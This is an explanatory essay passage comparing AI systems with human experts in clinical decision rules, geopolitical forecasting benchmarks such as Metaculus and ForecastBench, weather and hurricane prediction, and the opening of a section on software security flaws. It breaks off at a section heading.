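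Some evidence suggests that AI models are poor at listing possible diagnoses. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, tested models including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that all of them named the right final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time but failed to produce an appropriate list of possibilities in over 80 per cent of cases. This seems to conflict with the Boston results, where o1 did best against doctors at the start of a case. The two studies may have used different standards, since a list can include the right disease and still omit others that a careful doctor would want to rule out.

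Breadth of knowledge probably accounts for most of the machines' lead over an individual generalist, and reasoning for much of the difference between one machine and another. Researchers could separate the two properly by comparing machines with specialists on cases from the specialists' own field. Knowledge would then be nearly equal, so any remaining lead would have to come from reasoning.

### When the patient doesn't fit the rule

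A rule is based only on the patients its designers studied, so it may work less well for patients who differ from them. One of the three studies in which the ankle rule did badly included only military patients, and Gomes and colleagues suggest that the way these patients reported their symptoms may have affected the result. The rule depends on patients reporting pain, which a soldier who wants to get back to training has a reason to hide.

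Meehl knew formulas had this weakness. He imagined one that correctly predicts that a man will go to the cinema every week. If the man has just broken his leg, anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, even without data on how often people with broken legs go to the cinema. But clinicians who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many such exceptions, which makes the predictions worse.

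Knowing why a rule works helps people tell real exceptions from imagined ones. Suppose the basketball player had diabetes that had damaged the nerves in her feet. She might walk across the room and feel nothing when the nurse pressed a broken bone. She would pass the test because two of the three signs depend on pain she can't feel, and the third partly does. A nurse who understood this would order an X-ray anyway, while one who knew only the rule would send her home.

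## Forecasting elections, wars and markets

Forecasts of world events are harder to judge than a nurse's assessment of an ankle, which an X-ray can soon check. If someone gives a ceasefire a 70 per cent chance and the fighting continues, the forecast may still have been the best anyone could make. Researchers therefore score forecasters on many questions, but the way they calculate the scores can make real differences in ability look tiny.

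### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* defines it as the sum of squared differences between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. On a single yes-or-no question, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

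Suppose an event really has a 0.7 chance. Someone who says 0.7 can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who says 0.6 can expect 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first part, 0.21 here, is irreducible uncertainty. Better reasoning can remove only the second part, which is 0.01.

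Noticing an advantage that small takes many questions. Over 100 independent questions like this one, the worse forecaster would tie or come out ahead about one time in six. It takes about 340 questions for the better forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out luck.

The same advantage can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose a shipping company can send a vessel by a long route for an extra £65,000, or by a short route and lose £100,000 if there is a blockade. If the true chance of a blockade is 0.7, the short route costs £70,000 on average. A company that believes the chance is 0.7 takes the long route, while one that believes it is 0.6 takes the short route and loses an extra £5,000 per voyage on average. Over 1,000 voyages, that comes to £5 million. But if the long route cost only £30,000 extra, both companies would take it, and the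 better forecast would save no money.

The Brier score is particularly insensitive to errors in forecasts of rare disasters. If a war has a 3 per cent chance of breaking out, a forecaster who says 1 per cent can expect to score only 0.0004 worse than one who says 3 per cent. A government that relied on the 1 per cent forecast would underestimate the risk by a factor of three.

The floor of 0.21 can also drop. Suppose an analyst can sort these events into two equal groups, one with a 0.9 chance and the other with a 0.5 chance. The average is still 0.7, but the analyst's expected score falls to (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17. The analyst may have lowered the floor by using new information, such as a spy's report. But if the analyst read only the same newspapers as everyone else, the others had mistaken their own limits for irreducible uncertainty. It is hard to know which forecasters have made this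 mistake, because nobody can observe the true chance of a single election.

### What made people accurate

Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community's research agency paid five university groups to compete at forecasting hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led one group, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers worldwide. Mellers (2014) reports that it produced the best forecasts two years in a row.

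The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to take a short course in probabilistic reasoning and some to work in teams. Both improved accuracy, and because the assignment was random, the gains can't be explained by cleverer people choosing the training or the teams. The project also put its most accurate forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, together in elite teams.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events. Participants who were more intelligent, knew more about politics or updated their forecasts more often were more accurate. The best forecasters saw forecasting as a skill that needs deliberate practice and constant attention to the news. According to Tetlock, commitment to updating and self-improvement is roughly three times as powerful as intelligence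 in predicting who becomes a superforecaster.

That comparison probably understates the effect of intelligence. The participants were already above average, and a narrow range of ability weakens its correlation with performance, as it does in studies of skilled workers. Updating also helps partly because it brings in newer information, since someone who revises a forecast a week before an election has seen polls that weren't available a month earlier. Still, a diligent person of moderate ability could evidently do better than a brilliant one who made a forecast and never revised it.

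### Are people already near the limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at geopolitical forecasting, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that there are few real-world mental tasks in which machines can far outperform people, as they have in chess. In many other tasks, including geopolitical forecasting, they think a high rate of error is unavoidable and human performance is "essentially near that limit".

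*Limits of Prediction*, an article published by the CIA, also attributes analysts' errors to limits that nobody can remove, such as sudden breaks in a trend. But the existence of a limit doesn't mean people are near it, as with Chollet's bound on intelligence. Training and teamwork reduced errors in the Good Judgment Project, so untrained individuals, at least, were not at the limit.

The prediction is also hard to falsify. Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. If a machine won only because it was better calibrated, Narayanan and Kapoor could argue that it hadn't meaningfully outperformed people. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, lists the forecasting prediction among those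 that events have falsified or soon will, though machines that only match people don't falsify it.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has given the same questions to AI bots and to its "Pros", people with excellent records on the site. Typical questions in early 2026 were how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. *FutureEval Spring Results* explains that ten Pros had three days to forecast each question and could discuss it. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on other questions, then compared the two teams' combined forecasts.

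For each question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b* / *h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the human Pros gave to what actually happened. When the Pros say 0.7 and the bots say 0.6, the bots score −15.4 if the event happens and +28.8 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 0.7, their expected score is about −2.2, so being wrong by ten percentage points on every such question would lower their average score by only about two points.

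The table shows the bots' average scores. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the latest score with a p-value of 0.935. The last range is a rough calculation from that p-value.

| Season | Bots' score | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
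| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026 that difference had almost vanished. The p-value means that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this big 93.5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean the teams are 93.5 per cent likely to be equal. The range is wide enough that either team could have a sizeable lead.

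Individual Pros still did well. In spring they would have taken nine of the top ten places on a combined leaderboard, and in summer they took six of the top ten, including the top four. Combining more bots did not help either, since all 274 together scored −12.08 against the Pros.

The spring tournament also tested fairly cleanly whether more reasoning improves forecasts. Metaculus ran eight models at two levels of reasoning, using the same prompt throughout, and all eight scored higher when they reasoned for longer. If reasoning made no difference, the chance of that would be about 1 in 256, though the eight comparisons aren't fully independent because the models answered the same questions. One version of GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against the other bots with more reasoning and 4.6 with less. So better use of roughly the same news improved accuracy, at least among bots that forecast less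 well than the best people.

Machines are also catching up in public competitions. In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete on about fifty questions each season. People took the top two places in the spring 2026 cup and an AI system from the company Preseen came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by the blogger Scott Alexander. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares these contests to exhibition matches because they are less rigorous than a direct comparison.

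### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays £1 and sells for 36p implies that the event has about a 36 per cent chance of happening.

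In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final answer. The p-value for a difference from superforecasters was 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These p-values mean only that the test didn't detect a difference, and 0.14 is not strong evidence that there isn't one.

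Machines had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard by July. Many dataset questions depend on looking up a long series of figures and calculating how often it rises or falls, which suits a machine. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute had not seen an AI system do before.

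However, some market questions are just as easy to answer from data. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites two of the institute's own examples, whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Someone with sports or climate records could make a good start on either without political judgment.

### A baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, but its objections are serious. The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. They worked largely alone and had little opportunity to update their forecasts, even though updating and teamwork were two of the main reasons superforecasters were good. The AI systems answered different questions later, so the institute has to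 estimate how much harder or easier those questions were.

For market questions, the adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus that of the market price on the day forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, reports that on the 57 market questions with known outcomes, superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220. The 95 per cent range for each adjusted score is several times wider than the gap between them.

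The comparison in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* also favours people in one respect. One reader complains that it sets a single model against a crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than the forecasts of most of its members. That criticism was fair for single models, but less so for Cassi, which combines several. It isn't obvious which side the comparison favours overall.

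### Copied prices and lucky entrants

Entrants can also see a market price for each market question, taken ten days before their forecasts are due. A machine can therefore score well by copying the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts, for example, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus calculates how much the prices help. On a scale where always answering 0.5 earns 50 points, the benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without prices and 68.1 with them. They would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the prices unchanged. So the models did very little useful forecasting of their own, and their attempts to improve on the prices lowered their score.

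Most other entrants had the same problem. Of the 527 that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison is a little harsh on them, because it uses a price ten days newer than the one they saw. But even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying it.

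Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36 per cent seemed about right. But in their case the adjusted score suggests that they added something to the market price.

With hundreds of entrants, a few will look good by luck. Dominus counts 90 whose results are compatible with being no better or worse than the market. If that were true of all 90, about two would still appear significantly better on an uncorrected test, and two did. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had raised this concern, and one warned that with enough evaluations some system would eventually pass "by chance".

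Dominus still takes Cassi and the superforecasters seriously because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This reasonably defends the superforecasters' result but not Cassi's, because the institute had singled out Cassi for leading the same leaderboard. New questions would be a fairer test.

The Metaculus comparison is less vulnerable to these problems. Its Pros and bots answer the same live questions, the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts, and Metaculus picks its bot team using other questions. The bots could still find prices for similar questions online, but so could the Pros. The comparison's main weaknesses are that it has few questions and they all resolve within months.

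The choice of baseline matters in financial forecasting too. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, reports that a startup called Samaya forecast company earnings more accurately than Wall Street analysts 40 times out of 50. If the two were equally good and the results were independent, the chance of at least 40 wins would be about one in 80,000. But large American companies report earnings above analysts' estimates about three times in four. Someone who added a little to every estimate might therefore be closer than the analysts about three times in four, and would then win at least 40 out of 50 about a quarter of the time. To show skill, Samaya would have to beat both the analysts and this simple rule.

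### What parity could mean

People and machines might have become equally accurate because both have reached the limit of what anyone can foresee. The computer scientist Daniel Reeves has argued that such a limit may be close. In a 2010 study, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3 per cent for sports and 6 per cent for film takings. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep their teams evenly matched, so even a large improvement in forecasting looks small. Reeves and his colleagues had considered this and found that markets had little advantage in lopsided games either. But the results don't apply directly to geopolitics. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than always guessing 50 per cent, while the Metaculus Pros' score on their questions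 was 0.13 better.

Alexander tries to estimate how much forecasting could still improve by comparing it with earlier advances, including the rise of chess engines. If a market gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that later happened, he estimates that the best possible AI would, on average, have given it 54, 56 or 62 per cent, depending on the comparison. He admits these figures are very rough and partly based on an AI's calculations.

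Even the smallest of these improvements would take real skill, because the forecaster would have to find differences between questions that all look like coin tosses to good human forecasters. A well-calibrated forecaster could give the actual outcomes an average probability of 54 per cent by sorting such questions into two equal groups, one with a 64 per cent chance and one with a 36 per cent chance. That would reduce the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.23. To average 62 per cent, the groups would need chances of about 75 and 25 per cent, for a score of 0.19.

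Machines may instead be on their way past the human level, and their recent progress fits this. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, which summarises Metaculus's research up to May, a projection from the Forecasting Research Institute's data put parity on ForecastBench at around November 2026. The institute announced parity in July. But the bots' Metaculus score rose far too little between spring and summer to distinguish the change from chance, and two seasons of scores near zero could be either a ceiling or a pause.

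De Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and has since changed his mind. He still thinks their judgement is generally worse than people's. Their advantage is that they can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The models also have faults that developers can probably fix, such as failing to read some web pages.

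If de Neufville is right, much of the machines' success comes from speed and information rather than better reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could then hold in a weaker form, because people could have an AI do the reading but make the final judgement themselves. *AI Forecasting in 2026* mentions an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. But such an assistant is much more sophisticated than the "simple automated tools" in the original prediction.

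Forecasts about AI are strong evidence against a general ceiling on forecasting accuracy. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it solved one. One surprise proves little, since things with a 5 per cent chance do happen. But irreducible uncertainty should produce errors in both directions. If the errors keep going the same way, forecasters could improve by shifting their estimates, so they can't be at the limit.

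Parity on ordinary questions may not extend to the ones that matter most to governments. A minister wants to know how a treaty would change the chance of war, not just how likely war is. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute plans to test causal forecasts with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times, which they can't do with a real war.

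The tests may also be too small to show who is better. In spring 2026 the bots' average score on 99 shared questions had a standard error of about 1.8 points. At that level of noise, Metaculus would need about 330 shared questions to have an even chance of detecting a two-point lead. An AI team could therefore be enough better than the Pros to save the shipping company millions without the published results showing a clear difference.

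### What would settle it

The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. A decisive test would have to give people and AI systems the same new questions at the same time and let them all update their forecasts. The people should include experienced teams, and the organisers should choose the AI systems in advance instead of picking the winners afterwards. At least half of the questions should have no market price to copy. The test would also need many hundreds of questions, spread across different countries and topics so that one surprise didn't decide a large share of the answers.

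If machines clearly won such a contest, and won the next by a wider margin, that would show people had not been near the limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be wrong. A limit near human level would be much more likely if several new generations of models improved at other kinds of reasoning but still only matched the best human teams at forecasting. One contest couldn't show this, because it takes several generations of models to see whether forecasts stop improving as ability rises.

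Researchers could look for room for improvement more quickly by averaging the human and machine forecasts, choosing the weights on old questions and testing the combination on new ones. If the combination reliably beat both, each must have missed something the other captured, so neither could have been at the limit of accuracy. If it beat neither, both might have reached the limit, or both might have missed the same things.

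## Weather forecasting: known physics and a limit on foresight

Weather forecasters around the world can check their accuracy every day, unlike people who forecast elections and wars. In the early 1900s, Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed using the laws of motion, heat and gases to calculate tomorrow's weather from today's. Physics-based forecasts still rely on those laws, so their improvement since then shows what helps people predict the weather once they understand the basic physics.

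The equations were of little use at first. Lewis Fry Richardson tried to solve a simplified version by hand, with limited success. Researchers at Princeton made the first computer forecasts in 1950, but only of weather that had already happened. Researchers in Stockholm began forecasting future weather by computer in 1954.

### A day per decade

*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that forecasts three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. In a set of slides, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2014) reported a faster gain of about two days per decade for its ensemble forecasts. An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, which shows how uncertain the outcome is.

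Better observations account for some of the gain. In February 2014, a six-day forecast for Europe went badly wrong, and researchers traced much of the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast and kept that area close to the real weather, the error over Europe fell by about half. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere, which has far fewer weather stations, used to be much worse than those for the Northern. Southern forecasts caught up after 1999, when forecasters learned to use satellite data properly.

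Computing power has grown about tenfold every five years since the 1980s. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimate that ten times as much computing improves three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree. At that rate, a decade's hundredfold growth would improve them by two-thirds of a degree. Across weather and four other fields, including chess, they attribute between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement to computing. Those figures may overstate computing's contribution, because observations and methods improved over the same period and their effects are hard to separate from those of computing.

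Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, separated the causes differently. They used forecasts for past years that all came from one unchanging system, so any improvement over time had to come from additional observations. They concluded that better models contributed most, that better estimates of the starting conditions made a large difference around 2000, and that additional observations contributed less. But the forecasts cover only years after the first weather satellites, so the comparison leaves out what was probably the biggest improvement in observations.

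Neither study gives percentages for how much observations, computing and methods each contributed in weather forecasting alone. Bauer and colleagues think the contributions are hard to separate because each depends on the others. For example, a more accurate model lets forecasters use measurements they would otherwise have to discard.

### How errors grow

Every forecast starts from measurements with small errors. The atmosphere is chaotic, so these errors multiply. If they double every two days, they grow tenfold in about 6.6 days (2 × log₂10). Measurements ten times as accurate would therefore add about 6.6 days before the forecast becomes equally bad. Each further tenfold improvement would add another 6.6 days, without limit.

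The model's own faults add errors too. ECMWF uses an equation that covers both:

d*E*/d*t* = (*aE* + *S*)(1 − *E*/*E*∞)

Here *E* is the average error, *a* is the rate at which errors multiply, and *S* is the rate at which the model's faults add error. *E*∞ is the level at which errors stop growing because the forecast no longer resembles the real weather.

This equation helps explain why nobody can neatly divide the gain between better measurements and better models. Suppose errors double every two days, and that at first the model's faults add error as fast as the measurement errors grow. Tenfold better measurements would then extend the forecast by only about 1.7 days. A tenfold better model would also add 1.7 days, but improving both would add the full 6.6. Nearly half of that gain depends on making both improvements, so it can't be credited to either one alone.

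In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that even a perfect model could forecast the weather only a limited time ahead, because errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones. A thundercloud can form within an hour, while a large storm system takes days. Errors in small features soon spread to larger ones, which is the original meaning of the "butterfly effect".

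A made-up example shows why this leads to a limit. Suppose errors take seven days to spread from storm systems to the largest weather patterns, and half as long, 3.5 days, to reach storm systems from features half their size. Each further halving in size halves the time again. Forecasts of the largest patterns then last seven days if forecasters make errors about storm systems, and 10.5 days if they measure storm systems perfectly and make errors only about the next size down. Further improvements extend the forecasts to 12.25 days and then 13.1. The total never reaches 14 days, however fine the measurements are.

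*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that in ICON, a physics-based weather model, the tiniest starting errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so making them even smaller helps less and less. Physics-based models in general behave roughly this way.

### Is the limit two weeks?

People often credit Lorenz with the usual figure of two weeks, but it came from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this history and point out that Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that drive and damp real storms. Lorenz later accepted that criticism. They also list more recent estimates:

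| Basis of the estimate | Limit |
|---|---|
| Today's starting errors cut tenfold, mid-latitudes | about 15 days |
| Models detailed enough to simulate storm clouds, mid-latitudes | 17 days |
| The same kind of model, tropics | more than 20 days |
| Average of an ensemble | about 23 days |

The estimates differ partly because they refer to different things. An ensemble average loses the details but keeps the broad pattern, which can be predicted further ahead. Bauer and colleagues put the limit for predicting small-scale events at hours to days.

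Current forecasts haven't reached any of the limits in the table. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the best version of Pangu-Weather, an AI model, gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. If the limit is 15 days and the useful range keeps growing by a day per decade, reaching the limit would take more than fifty years.

Vonich and Hakim think the real limit may be much further away. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to forecast the weather of 2020. They compared each forecast with what happened, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments cut errors at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and reduced them for all 732 starting times. In a subset of 61, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

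Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depend on knowing the outcome. The forecasts might show that a sufficiently accurate starting point exists, but the adjustments could also have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather. Its errors at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather couldn't use all of the adjusted information, but the difference suggests that much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

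A further problem is that AI weather models don't reproduce the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that errors spread to larger scales as they should, but very small errors at first grew too slowly. Long-range forecasting is easier in a model where small errors grow slowly. Vonich and Hakim answer that they compared their forecasts with the real atmosphere, so small-scale errors may matter less to large patterns than Lorenz thought. That is possible, but a forecast made without knowing the outcome would be far better evidence.

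### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) first used AI models in its real-time forecasting in 2025. Its forecasters look at many models before issuing an official forecast of each storm's position and strength. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the results for the 2025 Atlantic storms. The table shows average position errors in nautical miles. ECMWF and GFS are the main European and American physics-based models, and the simple rule uses only a storm's recent movement and the paths of past storms.

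| Hours ahead | DeepMind | NHC forecasters | ECMWF | GFS | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 26 | 31 | 38 | 46 | 89 |
| 48 | 41 | 49 | 65 | 79 | 191 |
| 72 | 67 | 81 | 103 | 129 | 294 |
| 96 | 112 | 114 | 126 | 221 | 377 |
| 120 | 173 | 169 | 175 | 362 | 429 |

Google DeepMind's model had a clear lead at two and three days but had lost it by day five. It had no such lead over the forecasters in predicting maximum wind speed. At 48 hours, its average error was 12.3 knots and the forecasters' was 13.1, but at 120 hours its error was 21.9 knots and theirs was 20.4. The European physics-based model was off by 24.3 knots at 48 hours, slightly worse than a simple rule based on past storms.

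The number of forecasts makes these results look more certain than they are. The 48-hour figures cover 135 forecasts of only 11 storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors.

The 2026 season has added to the evidence in favour of DeepMind's model. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September its five-day position errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30 per cent lower than those of the official forecasts. It predicted wind speed about as well as the forecasters did, and a method that combines several models and corrects their usual errors predicted wind speed better than both.

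ECMWF's own AI model predicted storms' positions about as well as DeepMind's in 2025, but its predictions of wind speed were worse than using averages from past storms. A correction introduced in August 2026 cut those errors to a third in tests on the 2025 storms. The developers could correct the errors because they knew the model consistently predicted winds that were too weak.

The official forecasts aren't a pure measure of human ability either. Forecasters can see DeepMind's output before they issue their own, so they should be able to match its accuracy by copying it. But they try not to change a forecast sharply every six hours, because people may be organising an evacuation around it. Lowry says the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had much lower errors than the official ones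 but at first changed erratically.

Official position errors in the eastern Pacific had levelled off in recent years, but the 2025 results show that forecasters had not yet reached the limit that chaos sets on prediction. DeepMind's average error at four days that year was 57 nautical miles, while the forecasters' was 78. The forecasters also set accuracy records, although the storms were somewhat easier than usual to predict.

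### Understanding, data or cheaper computing?

Hassanzadeh and colleagues have the best evidence on whether AI models understand the atmosphere better. They trained models to predict past weather from present weather, and one could reconstruct the weather up to 6.5 days in the past, compared with 9.1 days for a similar model predicting the future. Reconstructing past weather should be practically impossible because friction and mixing destroy information, just as nobody can tell from a cup of milky coffee where the milk went in. When researchers run physical equations backwards, small errors grow rapidly.

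Their explanation is that the AI models have learned a smoothed version of the atmosphere. The training data leave out small, fast features, so the models learn how those features affect larger ones on average, but not how quickly errors grow in the small ones. This makes the models less realistic but their forecasts more accurate. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward 24 hours or one hour at a time. Errors in the one-hour version grow more like those in a physics-based model, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. Some of that loss may come from taking 24 times as many steps.

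Learning a system's workings more completely can make forecasts of it worse. This also happened in a much simpler artificial system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained on every detail behaved realistically, but their errors in forecasting the slow variables were about seven times as large as those of models trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals.

AI models learn some real physics. When Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions, the changes on average strengthened the circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics, which other researchers had already found to be too weak in the standard weather records. But no one has obtained a new theory of storms from these models. In Michigan Public (2025), the former NHC forecaster James Franklin says the models find patterns in past weather "in very subtle ways that a person could not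 extract on their own". These patterns resemble Noah Smith's "cloud laws", though so far they have given the models only a moderate lead over forecasters.

Better use of data probably explains most of that lead. Forecasting from past weather alone was once estimated to require about 10^30 years of records, because forecasters would have to wait for a nearly identical day to recur. AI models work with about 40 years, partly because they can apply what happened in one region to another. They still depend on the older science, because a physics-based model produced the records they learn from, filling the gaps between observations.

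AI models also benefit, less directly, from needing less computation. Once trained, they use orders of magnitude less per forecast than physics-based models, so they can easily produce large ensembles. DeepMind's hurricane figures are averages of an ensemble, while the ECMWF and GFS figures in the table come from single forecasts. Averaging explains much of DeepMind's lead over the American model at five days but little of it at two. Averaging the American model's own ensemble reduced its five-day error from 362 nautical miles to 192, not far from DeepMind's 173, but reduced its 48-hour error only from 79 to 68, compared with DeepMind's 41.

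AI models that learn from past weather work least well when the weather is unlike anything in the records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list unprecedented extremes among the models' known failures and cite a 2026 paper in which physics-based models forecast record-breaking weather better. That is a serious weakness in a warning system, because people most need warning of a storm stronger than any before it. A model with a lower average error could still be the worse choice for such a storm.

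### Hurricane Melissa

A good forecast protects people only if they act on it, and even then some losses are hard to prevent. Hurricane Melissa hit western Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, the strongest class. Five days earlier, the US National Hurricane Center had predicted that it would rapidly strengthen to Category 4. Four days before landfall, the official forecast predicted that a major hurricane would cross western Jamaica, and the forecast position was off by only 11 nautical miles, according to the US weather agency NOAA. DeepMind's model did as well or slightly better.

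The American GFS model kept predicting that Hurricane Melissa would turn out to sea, so anyone who relied on it alone might have seen no reason to prepare. Gizmodo reports that the model's five-day forecasts were off by over 500 miles on average.

Even so, Melissa killed dozens of people in Jamaica and Haiti. The damage in Jamaica came to nearly US$9 billion, or about two-fifths of the country's annual output. Four days is long enough to move people to shelters and stock up on water, but not to rebuild roofs or harvest a season's crops. Many of the deaths were in Haiti, where heavy rain caused floods although the centre of the storm never came ashore. An accurate forecast of the storm's track does little for people beside a river if nobody warns them that it is about to flood or they have nowhere else to go.

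More accurate track forecasts would have prevented little of this. In 2025, DeepMind's 48-hour track forecasts were on average eight nautical miles more accurate than the forecasters', and a hurricane's damaging winds usually extend much further than that from its centre. A town in western Jamaica would have needed the same preparations under either forecast. Stronger roofs and safer shelters would probably have saved more than another eight miles of accuracy.

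## Finding security flaws in software

Programmers can usually remove a flaw they find in a program, unlike forecasters, who can't stop a hurricane they see coming. A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets somebody make a program do something its owner doesn't want, such as hand over files. An attacker who finds one may not need to steal a password or break any encryption.

One of the best-known kinds of security flaw is called "use-after-free". A program reserves some of the computer's memory, stores the address, and releases the memory when it has finished. Sometimes it mistakenly uses the old address again later, when something else may be stored there, and treats whatever is there as the original data. Often the program just crashes, but the flaw becomes dangerous if an attacker can choose what is stored at that address.

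Use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already given back, are well understood. Programmers have known for decades how they arise, and have tools that detect them when they occur in a running program. But the line that gives the memory back and the line that wrongly uses it may be in different files, and the error may occur only when events happen in an unusual order.

Even heavily inspected programs contain such flaws. One example is curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data over the internet. The project's public list of vulnerabilities, curl's *CVEs*, had 215 entries in early September 2026. Four of the latest 21 were use-after-free flaws, and one of those had been in the code since 2015.

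### Twenty-two flaws, then 271

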